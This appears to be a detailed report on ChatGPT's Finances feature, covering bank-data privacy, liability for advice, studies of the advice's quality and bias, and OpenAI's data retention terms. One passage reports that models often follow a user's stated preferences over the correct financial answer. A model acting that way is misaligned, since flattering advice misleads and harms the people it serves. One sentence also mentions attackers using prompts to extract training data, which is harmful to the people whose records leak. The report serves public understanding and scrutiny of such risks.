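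An account number can help a thief take money, but transactions reveal much more about the account's owner because they usually include a date, an amount and the name of a business. Regular payments to a fertility clinic suggest a medical history, and a run of payments to a betting site after every payday suggests a gambling problem. Monthly transfers can expose a relationship with someone who never agreed to share anything with OpenAI.

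All of this applies equally to budgeting apps. Christensen (2026), in *Four Things to Consider Before You Connect Your Bank Account to AI*, tells people to check the privacy settings of Monarch and Rocket Money too before linking an account. Choosing a budgeting app also doesn't fully keep the data out of AI training. According to Robinson, Plaid trained its own model for classifying transactions on data from across its network, with identifying details removed. That network includes most large budgeting apps.

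Shetty also raised a concern more specific to OpenAI. The launch announcement didn't address whether financial data could eventually support advertising, "despite the obvious incentives to do so". Her warning was about the future, because Pro subscribers see no ads, but it became more pressing in October, when OpenAI opened Finances to Free and Go users, who do see ads. Paolo Bietolini, an analytics engineer who works on tracking systems, wrote in a post quoted by PPC Land that the profiling would be "hard to ignore" if financial data fed into targeted ads. OpenAI says it does not build audience segments from conversations, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT to see your bank account*.

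OpenAI and Plaid reply that users are in control. Robinson writes that consumers decide what to share and which apps can see it, and can change their minds at any time through Plaid's website. This is a good answer mainly for people who have thought about what their statements reveal. Users also choose which accounts and types of data to share, not which transactions, so hiding one payment to a clinic means leaving out the whole account, which would make ChatGPT's spending totals incomplete.

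### What people add in conversation

People explain themselves in a chat, whereas in a budgeting app they mostly choose categories and set targets. Suppose someone's bank data shows $600 a month going to their mother. To get better advice, they might tell ChatGPT things their bank has no record of: first that the payments repay a loan, then that they borrowed the money after losing a job, and then that their partner doesn't know.

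OpenAI invites users to mention family loans and shared rent, and in May it described this broader context as "part of what makes this experience useful". ChatGPT also asks users questions, which led the TechRadar reviewer to mention buying gifts.

People plausibly tell ChatGPT more than they would type into a form, but the critics give no figure for how much more. Some of these details are useful, such as the fact that a partner pays half the rent. The objection is strongest for details that do little to improve the answer, such as the reason for a loan, and people can't easily tell which details those are in the middle of a conversation.

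Christensen, a professor and financial counsellor at Utah State University Extension, suggests using ChatGPT without linking accounts and giving it only rounded numbers and broad categories. Someone could say that they take home about $4,000 a month, pay $1,500 in rent and owe $3,000 on a card, and ask for a repayment plan. Without the transactions, ChatGPT couldn't search for forgotten subscriptions. Christensen also recommends first trying the AI assistant in the bank's own app, because the bank already has the data, but that assistant may not have data from accounts held elsewhere.

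OpenAI replies that users can delete financial memories and conversations, or use a temporary chat. These controls work but take some effort. Disconnecting a bank account doesn't delete what the user has typed about it, and a temporary chat can't use the linked accounts. A user who wants to discuss their actual spending without leaving a record therefore has to remember to delete the conversation afterwards, along with any memory ChatGPT saved from it.

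Most of this does not apply to a traditional budgeting app. But Monarch and Rocket Money now offer AI features, and the difference will shrink if their customers start using them to chat about money as people do with ChatGPT.

### Advice without liability

Andrew Lo, a finance professor who directs the MIT Laboratory for Financial Engineering, doesn't think lack of knowledge is the problem. "Clearly, AI has the [financial] expertise," he told CNBC, in an interview that MIT News summarised. He was talking about AI in general. PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI’s Ability to Offer Financial Advice* dates the interview to 6 April, more than five weeks before OpenAI launched Finances.

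Lo said that chatbots have no fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in a client's interest, and cannot suffer consequences for a mistake as a human adviser would. An adviser who breaches the duty can face regulatory penalties, lawsuits and sometimes criminal charges. Without that threat, the principle of putting the client first "has no teeth", Lo said in *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026). *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?* (Vereckey) covers a talk in which Lo gave the example of front-running, where someone who knows that a client is about to trade trades first and profits from the change in price. He said that a chatbot that did this to a user would not go to prison.

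Ordinary bad advice is a more likely problem than front-running, because Finances can't trade. For example, someone might link their current account but not a credit card on which they owe $5,000 at 27% interest. If ChatGPT then suggests investing their spare cash instead of paying off the card, following that advice for a year would cost them about $1,350 in interest, less whatever the investment earned. A client could try to recover such a loss from a human adviser, but it is much less clear who would pay if the advice came from a chatbot. Sebastian Benthall, a researcher at New York University School of Law, called the question of responsibility "really unresolved", according to IBTimes UK's *MIT Professor Warns AI Can Give Financial Advice*.

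Lo also worries that users won't notice bad advice, because a chatbot delivers all of its advice "with the same pleasant and convincing affect". A finance professor argues in Live Science that a tool that earns money from people's attention has a reason to sound confident, because that keeps people using it, including some who should have gone to a human. This applies most directly to the Free and Go plans, where OpenAI sells ads, though OpenAI also has an interest in keeping its paying subscribers.

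The liability argument is weak in one respect, because it compares ChatGPT with a human adviser who owes a fiduciary duty, and many advisers don't owe one. Stockbrokers and insurance agents can have different obligations from registered investment advisers, according to IBTimes UK. A federal rule meant to apply that duty to advice on moving retirement savings out of an employer's plan failed after the Trump administration stopped defending it in court. For many users, the realistic alternatives to ChatGPT are a relative or a web search, and no one is liable for what they learn that way either.

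The argument applies to budgeting apps to the extent that they give advice. An app that shows customers they spent $500 on restaurants leaves the decision to them, but if it starts telling them to spend no more than $450, it raises the same problem as ChatGPT.

OpenAI doesn't dispute Lo's premise. On its help page, it says that ChatGPT is not a fiduciary and tells users to consult a qualified professional before making decisions with legal, tax or investment consequences. The Next Web objected that this kind of disclaimer accompanies a product "designed to feel like professional financial advice". The advice to consult a professional is also hard to reconcile with Bloch's argument that good financial help should reach people who aren't wealthy, because people who can't afford an adviser are the least able to consult one.

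Lo thinks the problem can be solved, and his research group is working on it. He plans to train a model on US laws, regulations and court cases about financial ethics, so that it learns how people have cheated investors, and then release it to the public for free. This might well produce a chatbot that behaves like a good fiduciary. But a model can't pay damages, so to meet his objection about consequences, some company would still have to accept liability for the advice.

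For now, Lo recommends using chatbots to frame questions and compare options, but being "very, very careful" with specific calculations about one's own finances. Those calculations are the main reason to link an account.

### What financial advisers say

Shannon Reid is president of Osaic, a US wealth management firm with more than 10,000 advisers. At a company conference in November 2026, she said that ChatGPT keeps sending her messages offering to find subscriptions she is overpaying for. She said she would love that help, but there was no way she would give her bank account information to "a totally unregulated AI tool" (Cohen, 2026, *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT*).

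Reid also complained that ChatGPT and Meta's AI agent Muse quickly ask for card and bank details. This describes Muse better than Finances. Muse can pay for online purchases by card once the user approves, and people using Finances don't type their bank details into the chat.

Andrew Herzog, a certified financial planner, asked in The Daily Upside's *ChatGPT Can Now Give Advice By Linking to Clients’ Bank Accounts*, "If someone got bad advice, would they sue OpenAI?" He argued that advisers have something to lose because they have built a business on their advice. OpenAI also has a reputation to protect, but losing one client would hurt a small advisory firm far more. Chris Maudlin, an adviser at AlphaCore Wealth Advisory, called the feature "great" for basic budgeting and planning but said it would "always fail" people with complex needs.

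Advisers have an obvious interest in saying this, so Reid's warning deserves as much skepticism as Bloch and Perret's enthusiasm. Shares of LPL Financial and Charles Schwab fell in September on fears about Muse, according to Cohen. Reid warns people against consumer chatbots, but her firm, Osaic, is experimenting with the same technology for its own advisers, using Anthropic's Claude.

Still, the advisers make concessions that a pure sales pitch would leave out. Reid uses ChatGPT and Claude in her personal life, expects some people to use the finance tools, and accepts that not everybody needs an adviser at every stage of life. Lo, who isn't defending an advisory business, expects AI to support or handle about 80% of advisory work, but leaves complex tax situations and decisions involving family or health to humans. This is close to Maudlin's division between basic and complex needs, except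 that Lo doesn't say "always".

### Which changes would satisfy the critics

Comparing ChatGPT's feature with Anthropic's rival one helps separate objections to OpenAI's terms from objections to chatbots in general. Like ChatGPT, Claude has read-only access through Plaid (Keverenge, 2026, *Anthropic rolls out Claude Personal Finance with spending analysis and bill tracking*). But Anthropic promises no ads and no model training on financial conversations, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Launches Claude Personal Finance Ahead of Nasdaq Listing* (2026). Someone who objects only to ads and training should be more comfortable with Claude.

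| Objection | Does it apply to budgeting apps? | Would a ban on ads and training meet it? | What would meet it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactions reveal private life (Shetty) | Yes | No | Sharing less data |
| OpenAI could use the data for ads (Shetty, Bietolini) | Depends on the app's terms | Yes, if users trust it | Firm limits on use |
| Conversation leads to oversharing | Mainly those with a chatbot | Only partly | Saying less, or deleting more |
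| No liability for bad advice (Lo, Herzog) | Only if the app gives advice | No | A company that accepts an adviser's duty |
| Complex cases need a human (Maudlin) | Yes | No | Review by an adviser |

OpenAI could address the advertising objection by changing its terms, and some users can already address the training objection themselves. Gang Wang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, warned shortly before the launch that attackers might use a special prompt to extract financial documents from a model's training data. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Now Connect to Your Bank Account* reported the warning and noted that the training setting is on by default but users can turn it off. Gizmodo also accused OpenAI of breaking earlier promises about ChatGPT, and a reader who agrees would want limits that OpenAI can't change on its own.

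Better terms would not address Lo's complaint, which applies to Claude as much as ChatGPT, and would probably do little to satisfy Reid, who wants a human involved. A ban on advertising would answer one of Shetty's points, but she also objects that ChatGPT doesn't have a professional adviser's obligations to protect clients' privacy and act in their interests. Security experts' warnings about what an intruder could see also apply to any chatbot that holds the same data.

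Osaic's work with Claude could show how much of the advisers' objection is about chatbots themselves and how much is about who is responsible for the advice. If Osaic's advisers start using Claude on clients' accounts, an AI company will still receive the clients' data, but the clients can hold a human adviser responsible.

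## How good ChatGPT's financial advice is

Independent tests suggest that ChatGPT's broad advice on saving and investing is mostly sound. It is much less reliable on details, such as current rules and rates, and on setbacks, such as losing a job. Nearly all of those tests used general questions typed into a chatbot. There is less evidence on how well Finances performs with accounts linked, and most of it comes from OpenAI.

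### OpenAI's own benchmark

For the launch, OpenAI built a personal finance benchmark with more than 50 finance professionals, who graded ChatGPT's performance on "challenging personal finance tasks". The score, out of 100, is a weighted composite of expert-graded quality and accuracy. GPT-5.5 Thinking, then the default model in Finances, scored 79. GPT-5.5 Pro, which only Pro subscribers could use, scored 82.5.

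It is hard to tell how good a score of 79 is, because OpenAI didn't publish the tasks or the weights with it. If accuracy and quality counted equally, a model could reach 79 with 95 for accuracy and 63 for quality. It could also reach 79 with those scores reversed, and its answers would then often be wrong despite their high quality.

OpenAI gave no score for human planners on the same tasks, so a typical planner might score above or below 79. It also didn't report how much damage the wrong answers would have done. An answer that is off by $20 on a grocery budget may lose as many points as one that leaves out a $20,000 tax bill. It is unclear whether the tasks included data from linked accounts, which the feature is designed to use.

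The benchmark is most useful for comparing OpenAI's models with each other. GPT-5.5 Thinking scored higher than earlier models, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 3.5 points higher than that. But OpenAI has since moved ordinary chats to GPT-6 models, so these scores may no longer reflect the quality of advice users get.

GPT-5.5 did worse on an outside test, FinanceAgent, scoring 60% (SiliconANGLE, 2026). The test covers tasks such as analysing company earnings reports, so it has little bearing on household budgets.

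### The sample savings plan, line by line

The launch announcement includes one full written answer from Finances, the savings plan whose figures don't match its own table. The table covers spending from 1 February to 9 May, which is 98 days, or 3.22 months. Dividing each category's total by 3.22 gives the average monthly spending, and subtracting ChatGPT's monthly limit from that average gives the monthly saving. The last column below uses this calculation and does not come from OpenAI.

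| Category | Spent in 98 days | Monthly average | ChatGPT's monthly limit | Saving according to ChatGPT | Recalculated saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dining and drinks | $1,620 | $503 | $450 | $200 | $53 |
| Shopping | $1,250 | $388 | $300 | $200 | $88 |
| Transport | $1,450 | $450 | $400 | $150 | $50 |
| Groceries and household | $2,150 | $668 | $543 to $652 | $125 | $16 to $124 |
| Subscriptions and bills | $420 | $130 | None | $30 | $30 |
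| **Total** | | | | **$705** | **About $240 to $345** |

ChatGPT suggested spending $125 to $150 a week on groceries, which the table converts to a monthly limit. The recalculation leaves the $30 for subscriptions unchanged because it depends on which ones the user cancels.

ChatGPT's total is two to three times too high. The next step in its plan is to transfer $500 a month to savings automatically, but if the limits free up only $240 to $345, the user will be $155 to $260 short every month. The sample user earns $110,000 a year and could probably cover the shortfall. Someone with less money in their current account might have to reverse the transfer or pay an overdraft fee.

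A simple mistake is more likely than a recent rise in spending. If the user was spending $650 a month on dining by April, a $450 limit would save $200. But shopping would also have had to reach $500 a month and transport $550, both well above their averages. ChatGPT mentioned no such rise, and it wrote that it had based the plan mostly on February to April plus the first days of May.

The plan's priorities were better than its arithmetic. ChatGPT recognised that cancelling subscriptions would save little and focused on dining and shopping, as a human planner might have done. A user could keep those priorities and work out the savings with a calculator, but that would not catch a miscategorised transaction, which would distort the monthly averages.

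### Trials with linked accounts

Journalists' trials of Finances have been more favourable. In the TechRadar trials, ChatGPT asked about unusual purchases, as a careful adviser would, and found forgotten subscriptions. Both tasks depend on noticing transactions, which is easier to get right than projecting future savings.

Professionals have mixed opinions of the feature. In interviews summarised by ConsumerAffairs, they said its general guidance was solid but warned that it could overlook tax issues, estate planning or investment strategies that suit a particular person. This matches Maudlin's view, but it is only opinion.

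None of this evidence comes from a controlled test. In a good one, ChatGPT would answer the same household's questions with and without linked accounts, and financial planners would grade the answers without knowing which were which. OpenAI's launch example includes both kinds of answer but no grades, and the more specific answer contains the arithmetic error.

### A simulated lifetime of advice

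*AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough independent study of ChatGPT's advice, did not use linked accounts. The researchers asked 1,000 US adults to write three prompts for a chatbot: a description of their finances, a request for advice on spending, and a request for advice on investing. They kept 952 people's prompts after quality checks. They then simulated the lives of 1,000 people who followed all the advice of OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 every year from the age of 22.

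Each simulated year has the same steps:

1. The simulation picks prompts by a survey respondent of similar age, income and employment status, and replaces the figures in them with the simulated person's own.
2. GPT-5.2 answers in 200 words or fewer.
3. A second model converts the answer into dollar amounts for spending, bonds, shares and other assets.
4. The simulation draws the year's events, such as a pay rise, a job loss or a fall in the stock market, and works out what the person has left for the next year.

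In one example, a simulated 26-year-old who earned $68,810 and had $24,380 saved asked for ways "to go out more and enjoy my life without sacrificing my savings". GPT-5.2 suggested having an emergency fund, investing 15–25% of gross pay, and putting $300 to $600 a month in a separate account for fun. The second model converted this into $17,845 of saving for the year, or 29% of take-home pay, which is a lot for someone who had asked how to enjoy their money more.

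Following the advice would still improve most people's finances by economists' usual standards. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and in every age group more than a fifth had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. In the simulation, almost everyone owned shares, and virtually everyone had more than $10,000 by age 30. The portion of wealth in shares averaged about 65% and declined after about age 45, as standard theory recommends. Most of it was in diversified funds, with very little in individual companies, crypto or gold.

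These gains are for people who follow the advice every year for life. A single round of advice had a much smaller effect, raising the proportion of people who own shares by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### Where the advice falls short

The researchers compared GPT-5.2's advice with life cycle theory, the standard economic account of how to spread spending over a lifetime. In this theory, people save in good years to keep their spending fairly steady in bad ones.

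GPT-5.2 did worst at this after a job loss. Income in the simulation fell by about half, and the model's advice cut spending by a similar percentage, even for people with enough savings to avoid it. Suppose someone takes home and spends $4,000 a month, has $24,000 saved, and then loses their job and gets $2,000 a month in benefits. Their savings could cover the gap for a year, but advice like GPT-5.2's would have them halve their spending at once. The theoretical benchmark accounts for the uncertainty about how long unemployment will last, and it still has people draw on their savings.

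The model's advice also led people to save too much in general. In the researchers' version of the theory, a person chooses how much to spend each year, *c*, to maximise the expected sum of

β^t × c^(1−γ) / (1−γ)

over all years *t*. Here γ measures dislike of risk, and β is the weight on well-being a year from now compared with today. Economists usually put β slightly below 1, because people tend to prefer enjoying things sooner. The values that best fit GPT-5.2's advice were 5.3 for γ, which is ordinary, and 1.034 for β, which is not. With a β of 1.034, well-being at 55 counts about 2.7 times as much as well-being at 25.

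Retirees got similarly cautious advice. More than 98% of the withdrawals GPT-5.2 recommended were 4% of savings or less, in line with a popular rule of thumb. For someone with $1 million, 4% is $40,000 a year. Under the theory, retirees should spend faster because they don't benefit from money left when they die, although some people want to leave an inheritance.

Another weakness was rebalancing, which means selling some of what has risen to restore the original mix of investments. If someone has 60% of their savings in shares, and shares rise by 20% while everything else stays flat, shares will make up about 64% of the total. GPT-5.2 mostly advised people on where to put new savings and left existing savings in the riskier mix. Real households also neglect rebalancing, but GPT-5.2's recommendations showed about twice as much inertia.

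The researchers got very similar results when they repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Terra, a later OpenAI model, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. However, they ran GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting to approximate ordinary ChatGPT use. A model that reasons for longer, such as GPT-5.5 Thinking, which Finances used at launch, might do better. The study also left out credit cards, insurance and housing, so it didn't test how well ChatGPT handles card debt, the problem linked accounts seem most useful for.

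### Whether more data improves the advice

The study partly tests the main argument for linking accounts. People leave a lot out when they describe their finances to a chatbot. Their descriptions averaged 43 words, and only 34% included a dollar amount. Linked accounts would fill in many of the missing figures.

The researchers similarly added each simulated person's full details, including income, employment and current investments, to the prompts and asked the model directly for amounts. In a separate version, they wrote their own prompt with the same details and assumptions about taxes and investment returns, and told the model to act as a professional adviser trained in life cycle planning.

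| | People's own prompts | Own prompts plus full details | Researchers' prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving rates that are multiples of 10% | 31% | 18.7% | Fewer than with people's own prompts |
| Retirement withdrawals of 4% or less | 98.3% | 92.4% | Fewer than with people's own prompts |
| Spending after a job loss | Falls about as much as income | Nearly the same | Falls less and recovers faster |
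| Rebalancing | Very little | Very little | Very little |

Adding the details made GPT-5.2 rely somewhat less on round numbers and rules of thumb but hardly changed its advice after a job loss. The researchers' prompt improved the advice much more. Choukhmane and colleagues attribute this mainly to the prompt's content and framing, since the details alone had made little difference.

This result weakens the case for linking accounts to get advice on long-term saving and investing. If ChatGPT tells someone who has lost their job to cut spending too sharply, linking a savings account may not change that advice. Asking ChatGPT how long the savings could cover the lost income would probably help more. OpenAI could also build instructions like the researchers' into Finances, so that users wouldn't need to know what to ask. The result matters less for questions about transactions, such as how much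 someone spent on restaurants, because ChatGPT can't answer them without the data.

A chatbot can still give bad advice when it lacks facts, particularly in tax and business planning. Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?* (2026) describes how Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, told a chatbot that her husband was joining her firm and asked how to structure the business. It confidently recommended an S corporation, which has some tax advantages. Harrison knew enough to keep asking, and after she added more information, it recommended an LLC, another type of company. Most of what the chatbot needed to know concerned the couple's plans, which bank data would not have shown.

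### Facts, rules and rates

Consumer organisations have mostly tested whether chatbots get facts right, and ChatGPT has done poorly. In September 2025, Which?, a British consumer organisation, put 40 questions about money, law, health and consumer rights to six AI tools. Its experts gave ChatGPT 64%, the second-lowest score. One question asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, a deliberate mistake because the limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT missed the mistake and gave advice that could have led someone to break the tax rules.

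In 2026 Which? tested the free versions of five AI tools on 15 common questions, all about money. ChatGPT scored 60% overall, tied with Perplexity for last place, and 58% for accuracy. Google's Gemini came first with 68%. ChatGPT named a product that did not exist when asked for the best savings rates. It also referred someone looking for a lost pension to an advice service that had closed.

OpenAI replied that its own tests of ChatGPT with web search on gave different results, and Google objected that 15 questions were too few to be representative. Both replies have some merit, because savings rates change too often for a model to answer from memory, and a couple of bad answers can considerably change an average over 15 questions.

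The results also apply less directly to Finances, which works only in the United States, because some of the errors came from ChatGPT giving American information to British users. For instance, when the testers asked about travel insurance without mentioning their country, ChatGPT cited US websites. American users are less likely to have that problem, but they could still be given an outdated tax rate or told about a savings account that doesn't exist.

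Other tests have produced very different scores. Raconteur's *Investors warned over inaccurate AI guidance* reports that PsyFi Money, a financial comparison and research site, ranked ChatGPT first of five chatbots with 82 out of 100, but found errors in every model. *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026) reports research in which major AI models failed on 57% of financial questions.

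Newer models do very well on professional exams. *JFinBench* (Sugiura, Makino and Ishida, 2026) tested 12 models on 321 questions from six Japanese certification exams in accounting, tax, financial planning and banking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 both scored above 93%. The questions came from 2026 exams, so the models are less likely to have seen them in training.

These scores vary so widely partly because the tests measure different things. An exam question usually includes the facts needed to answer it, but someone who asks a chatbot for the best savings rate provides almost none, and the answer may have changed that day. The exam results suggest that a lack of financial knowledge is no longer the main weakness of the best models, which is also Lo's view. Out-of-date information and facts the user didn't mention are harder problems. Linked accounts can supply only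 some of the missing facts, and they don't fix out-of-date information.

Which? found that the chatbots did particularly well on tips for paying off debt. *'ChatGPT is wrong about credit all the time,' industry veteran says* (Sexton, 2026) reports the more critical view of Ali Ault, a US loan originator with 23 years' experience. Ault sells credit software and gave no test results. Both views could be right, because general tips for paying off debt are easy to find online, but the step that would most improve a particular person's credit score depends on what is in their credit file.

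### Different answers to the same question

ChatGPT can give different advice to someone who asks the same question twice. Choukhmane and colleagues ran each respondent's prompts five times. The typical variation (the median standard deviation) was $3,220 in recommended annual spending and 6.5 percentage points in the recommended portion invested in shares. Only a small part of this variation came from converting the advice into numbers. *Should a chatbot manage your bank account?* (Peat, 2026) describes a University of Georgia study that also found chatbots' financial advice inconsistent.

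A 6.5-point difference in the allocation to shares is small compared with the uncertainty of the stock market, but a difference of $270 a month matters more to someone on a tight budget. Asking the question several times is an easy way to see how much the advice varies.

Some differences in the advice people get are systematic. In the simulation, prompts by women led to 4.1% less wealth at 60 than prompts by men, a gap of about $60,000. Most of the gap arose because GPT-5.2 recommended a lower proportion of shares to women.

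To find out why, the researchers took the prompts that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman". The recommended change in diversified share holdings differed between men and women by 1.5 percentage points a year. About two-thirds of that gap came from what men and women had written, since women more often mentioned debt and safe investments. The other third came from the gender label alone. Adding labels for race made no detectable difference.

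Holding fewer shares also means less risk, so the gap isn't purely a loss to women, and some women may have asked for safer investments. That can't justify the third of the gap that came from the gender label, because the rest of the prompt was identical. Leaving gender out of a question won't necessarily avoid the problem, because ChatGPT may already have it from earlier conversations.

The effect may also differ between countries. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) contains examples of AI models advising Indian men to save at least 10% of their monthly income and Indian women to save a small amount, "even if it is just Rs. 100". The models also advised men to build an emergency fund of six months' expenses, but advised women to build one of three months' expenses. In these examples, the women received the riskier advice, because a smaller emergency fund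 would run out sooner if they lost their income.

Experience with AI mattered even more than gender in the US study. Prompts by people who had not recently used AI for financial advice led to 5.7% less wealth at age 60, or about $100,000, mainly because the advice they got from GPT-5.2 was to save less. This weakens the argument that Finances will help people who have never had an adviser, since many of them may also be new to asking chatbots about money.

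### Whether ChatGPT agrees too easily

GPT-5.2's advice in the simulation pushed people towards more saving and more diversified investments than they had chosen for themselves. This is reassuring, because a chatbot that tells people what they want to hear could reinforce their bad habits.

Stored preferences may be a bigger risk than a user's disagreement during a conversation. *The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on financial tasks for AI agents. When users disputed a correct answer, the models' performance fell only slightly or moderately. But most models failed when the task included information about the user's preferences that contradicted the correct answer.

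Finances collects this kind of information as financial memories. A user might tell ChatGPT that they like owning shares in a few companies they know well, and later ask how to invest for retirement. A good adviser would still recommend diversifying and explain why. The study suggests that a model might follow the preference instead, though it did not test household advice. Users can reduce the risk by asking ChatGPT to argue against their plan, or by asking in a temporary chat, where it doesn't use memories. If companies paid to have ChatGPT recommend their products, that would be a separate source of bias.

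### Whether people follow the advice

Financial advice helps or harms only the people who act on it. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 400 employees in South Korea who had workplace pensions. Participants divided an imaginary pension balance among 11 investment products, with a bonus that depended on performance. They then saw one of two AI recommendations, chosen at random, and could change their choices. Given the same information, GPT-4 Turbo had produced a risky portfolio and GPT-4o a more cautious one.

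After seeing the recommendation, 81% of participants changed their portfolios. Of those, 95% moved towards the advice, typically about halfway. Overall, about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations appeared in people's final choices. For example, if one group had been advised to put 60% in high-risk products and the other 20%, their final allocations would have differed by about 15 percentage points. Adding a short explanation made no detectable difference.

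People therefore took on more or less risk depending on which model advised them. Their portfolios' returns relative to risk did not detectably improve. The experiment used models from 2024 and imaginary balances. People might be more careful with their own pensions, or more trusting of a chatbot that can see their accounts.

Advice seems to have less influence when a decision depends on values. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split a possible £97 prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person and some with nobody. Participants preferred the AI's advice to the human's, but neither changed how much they gave.

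Surveys give a rougher idea of what happens outside experiments. In a survey of 4,000 people by the data company J.D. Power, 40% had used AI to help manage money in the previous three months, according to Michigan Public. More than a third of those users said it had helped them make smarter decisions, about the same proportion as for advice from banks. The largest group of users was people J.D. Power calls "overextended", who may be slightly over budget and have some debt. In another survey, reported by The Daily Upside, 90% of Gen Z users found AI's financial advice worthwhile or profitable.

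In a 2025 survey of 2,000 US adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice, according to PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026). If that means 19% of all adults, it looks high, because at J.D. Power's rate of use, nearly half of users would have lost that much. People may also blame the advice for an investment that fell with the market, just as satisfied users may credit it for one that rose.

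GPT-5.2 tends to recommend too much saving, but Choukhmane and colleagues suggest that a high target could partly make up for people's failure to reach it. If people move only halfway towards a savings target, as participants in the Korean experiment did with their pensions, someone who saves 5% of their pay and is told to save 25% would end up saving 15%. A person who followed the same advice exactly would spend years living on less than they could afford to spend.

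## What OpenAI may do with the financial data

When a user disconnects a bank, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days, but it keeps conversations about that data until the user deletes them. It may also use those conversations to train its models unless the user has turned training off.

### Four copies with different terms

Plaid and OpenAI can hold information about a single payment in four forms, each with its own terms. When a user pays a therapist $90, Plaid collects the transaction from the bank, and OpenAI stores a copy as synced data. If the user asks ChatGPT about health spending, the payment may appear in the answer and become part of a conversation. If the user adds that the sessions will continue until June, ChatGPT may save that as a financial memory.

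| Kind of data | Held by | Can it train OpenAI's models? | How long it lasts | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synced data | OpenAI | The privacy policy allows it unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after disconnection | Disconnect the account |
| Conversations | OpenAI | Yes, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Delete each chat |
| Financial memories | OpenAI | Probably, unless the user opts out | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Delete them on the Finances page |
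| Plaid's copy | Plaid | Only through what Plaid passes to OpenAI | Up to 30 days after disconnection, with legal exceptions | Disconnect the account in ChatGPT |

It is unclear whether OpenAI trains on synced data that never comes up in a conversation. Under the question "Is my financial data used for model training?", OpenAI's help page for Finances covers only conversations, which follow the user's general training setting. OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) counts "data from connected services" as user content, which OpenAI may use to train models. The policy therefore seems to allow training on a transaction the user never asked about, even though the help page suggests that only conversations are used.

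### Training is on by default

OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* says that the training setting, "Improve the model for everyone", is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. The page doesn't list Go there, but Go is also a personal plan, so it is safest for its subscribers to assume training is on until they check.

OpenAI doesn't train on data from Business, Enterprise, Edu or Healthcare workspaces by default, but it doesn't list Finances as available on those plans. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Wants ChatGPT to View Your Bank Accounts* wrongly described the training setting as opt-in, which could lead readers to think they had nothing to turn off.

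According to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*, opting out of training covers only new conversations. If someone links a bank in January and opts out in March, OpenAI may still train on their chats from those two months. Voice mode has a separate control. If a user gives an answer a thumbs up or thumbs down, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out. Someone who gives a thumbs down to a budget because it counted a card payment twice could let OpenAI train on every transaction in that chat.

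Deleting a chat later may not remove it from OpenAI's training data, because the privacy policy makes an exception for content that OpenAI has already de-identified and separated from the user's account for training. Removing a name helps, but a conversation that mentions someone's employer, their rent and a loan from a parent might still identify them to people they know. It is therefore safest to turn training off before linking an account.

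OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, though it may keep them for up to 30 days for safety. Its pages are inconsistent about what these chats can access. The Finances help page says they don't use linked accounts or memories, but the data controls page describes a personalised version that can use existing memories and plugins. A user who wants to keep their finances out of a temporary chat can turn personalisation off at the start. If they later save the chat, it becomes an ordinary one and the account's training setting applies.

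### What remains after disconnecting

Suppose a user has linked one current account, discussed it with ChatGPT for three months while allowing OpenAI to train on their chats, and saved a memory about a loan from their parents. They disconnect the account on 1 March and do nothing else.

| | 2 March | 1 April |
|---|---|---|
| Synced data | ChatGPT can't use it, but OpenAI may still have a copy | Deleted (the 30 days ended on 31 March) |
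| Plaid's copy for ChatGPT | Plaid may still have it | Deleted, except what the law allows or requires Plaid to keep |
| Conversations | All still there | All still there |
| Memory of the loan | Still in use | Still in use |
| De-identified training data | OpenAI may keep it | OpenAI may keep it |

On 1 April, ChatGPT can no longer look up what the user spent on restaurants in February. But if it answered that question in February, the figure is still in the old chat, perhaps with a list of the restaurants. To remove what remains, the user has to delete the chats and the memory separately. If they do so on 2 March, OpenAI has until 1 April to delete both from its systems.

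Users have to disconnect a linked credit report separately. Once a user disconnects Experian, OpenAI deletes the report data within 30 days, but again leaves past conversations and memories in place.

Plaid may also have more than one copy of the user's data. If the user has linked the same bank to Monarch, that authorisation is separate, and disconnecting ChatGPT doesn't affect it. Plaid's terms, quoted in ConductAtlas' *Plaid Terms of Use*, direct customers to my.plaid.com, where they can see which apps have accessed their data, disconnect those apps and ask Plaid to delete what it holds.

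OpenAI may keep deleted data beyond the 30-day limits to deal with fraud or abuse, for security, or when the law requires it.

### Uses other than training

OpenAI's launch announcement covered training, account disconnection, memories and temporary chats, but no other use of the data. IBTimes UK complained at the time that the company had not fully disclosed how it would handle financial data outside training.

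The privacy policy does list other uses, but it covers ChatGPT as a whole and has no separate rules for bank data. Under the version dated 10 September 2026, OpenAI may use personal data to:

- develop new features and conduct research
- personalise its services and market its own products
- detect fraud and misuse, which includes monitoring what users submit
- personalise advertisements for Free and Go users, subject to their settings.

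Turning off model training doesn't stop any of these uses. The policy doesn't promise Plus subscribers who have opted out that OpenAI will use their transactions only to answer their questions, though they might reasonably assume this.

OpenAI may also disclose personal data to vendors, affiliates, and a buyer in a merger or bankruptcy. It can share data with government authorities or other third parties to meet a legal obligation, or if it decides "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms. These clauses are common in privacy policies, but they matter more when they cover both bank data and private conversations.

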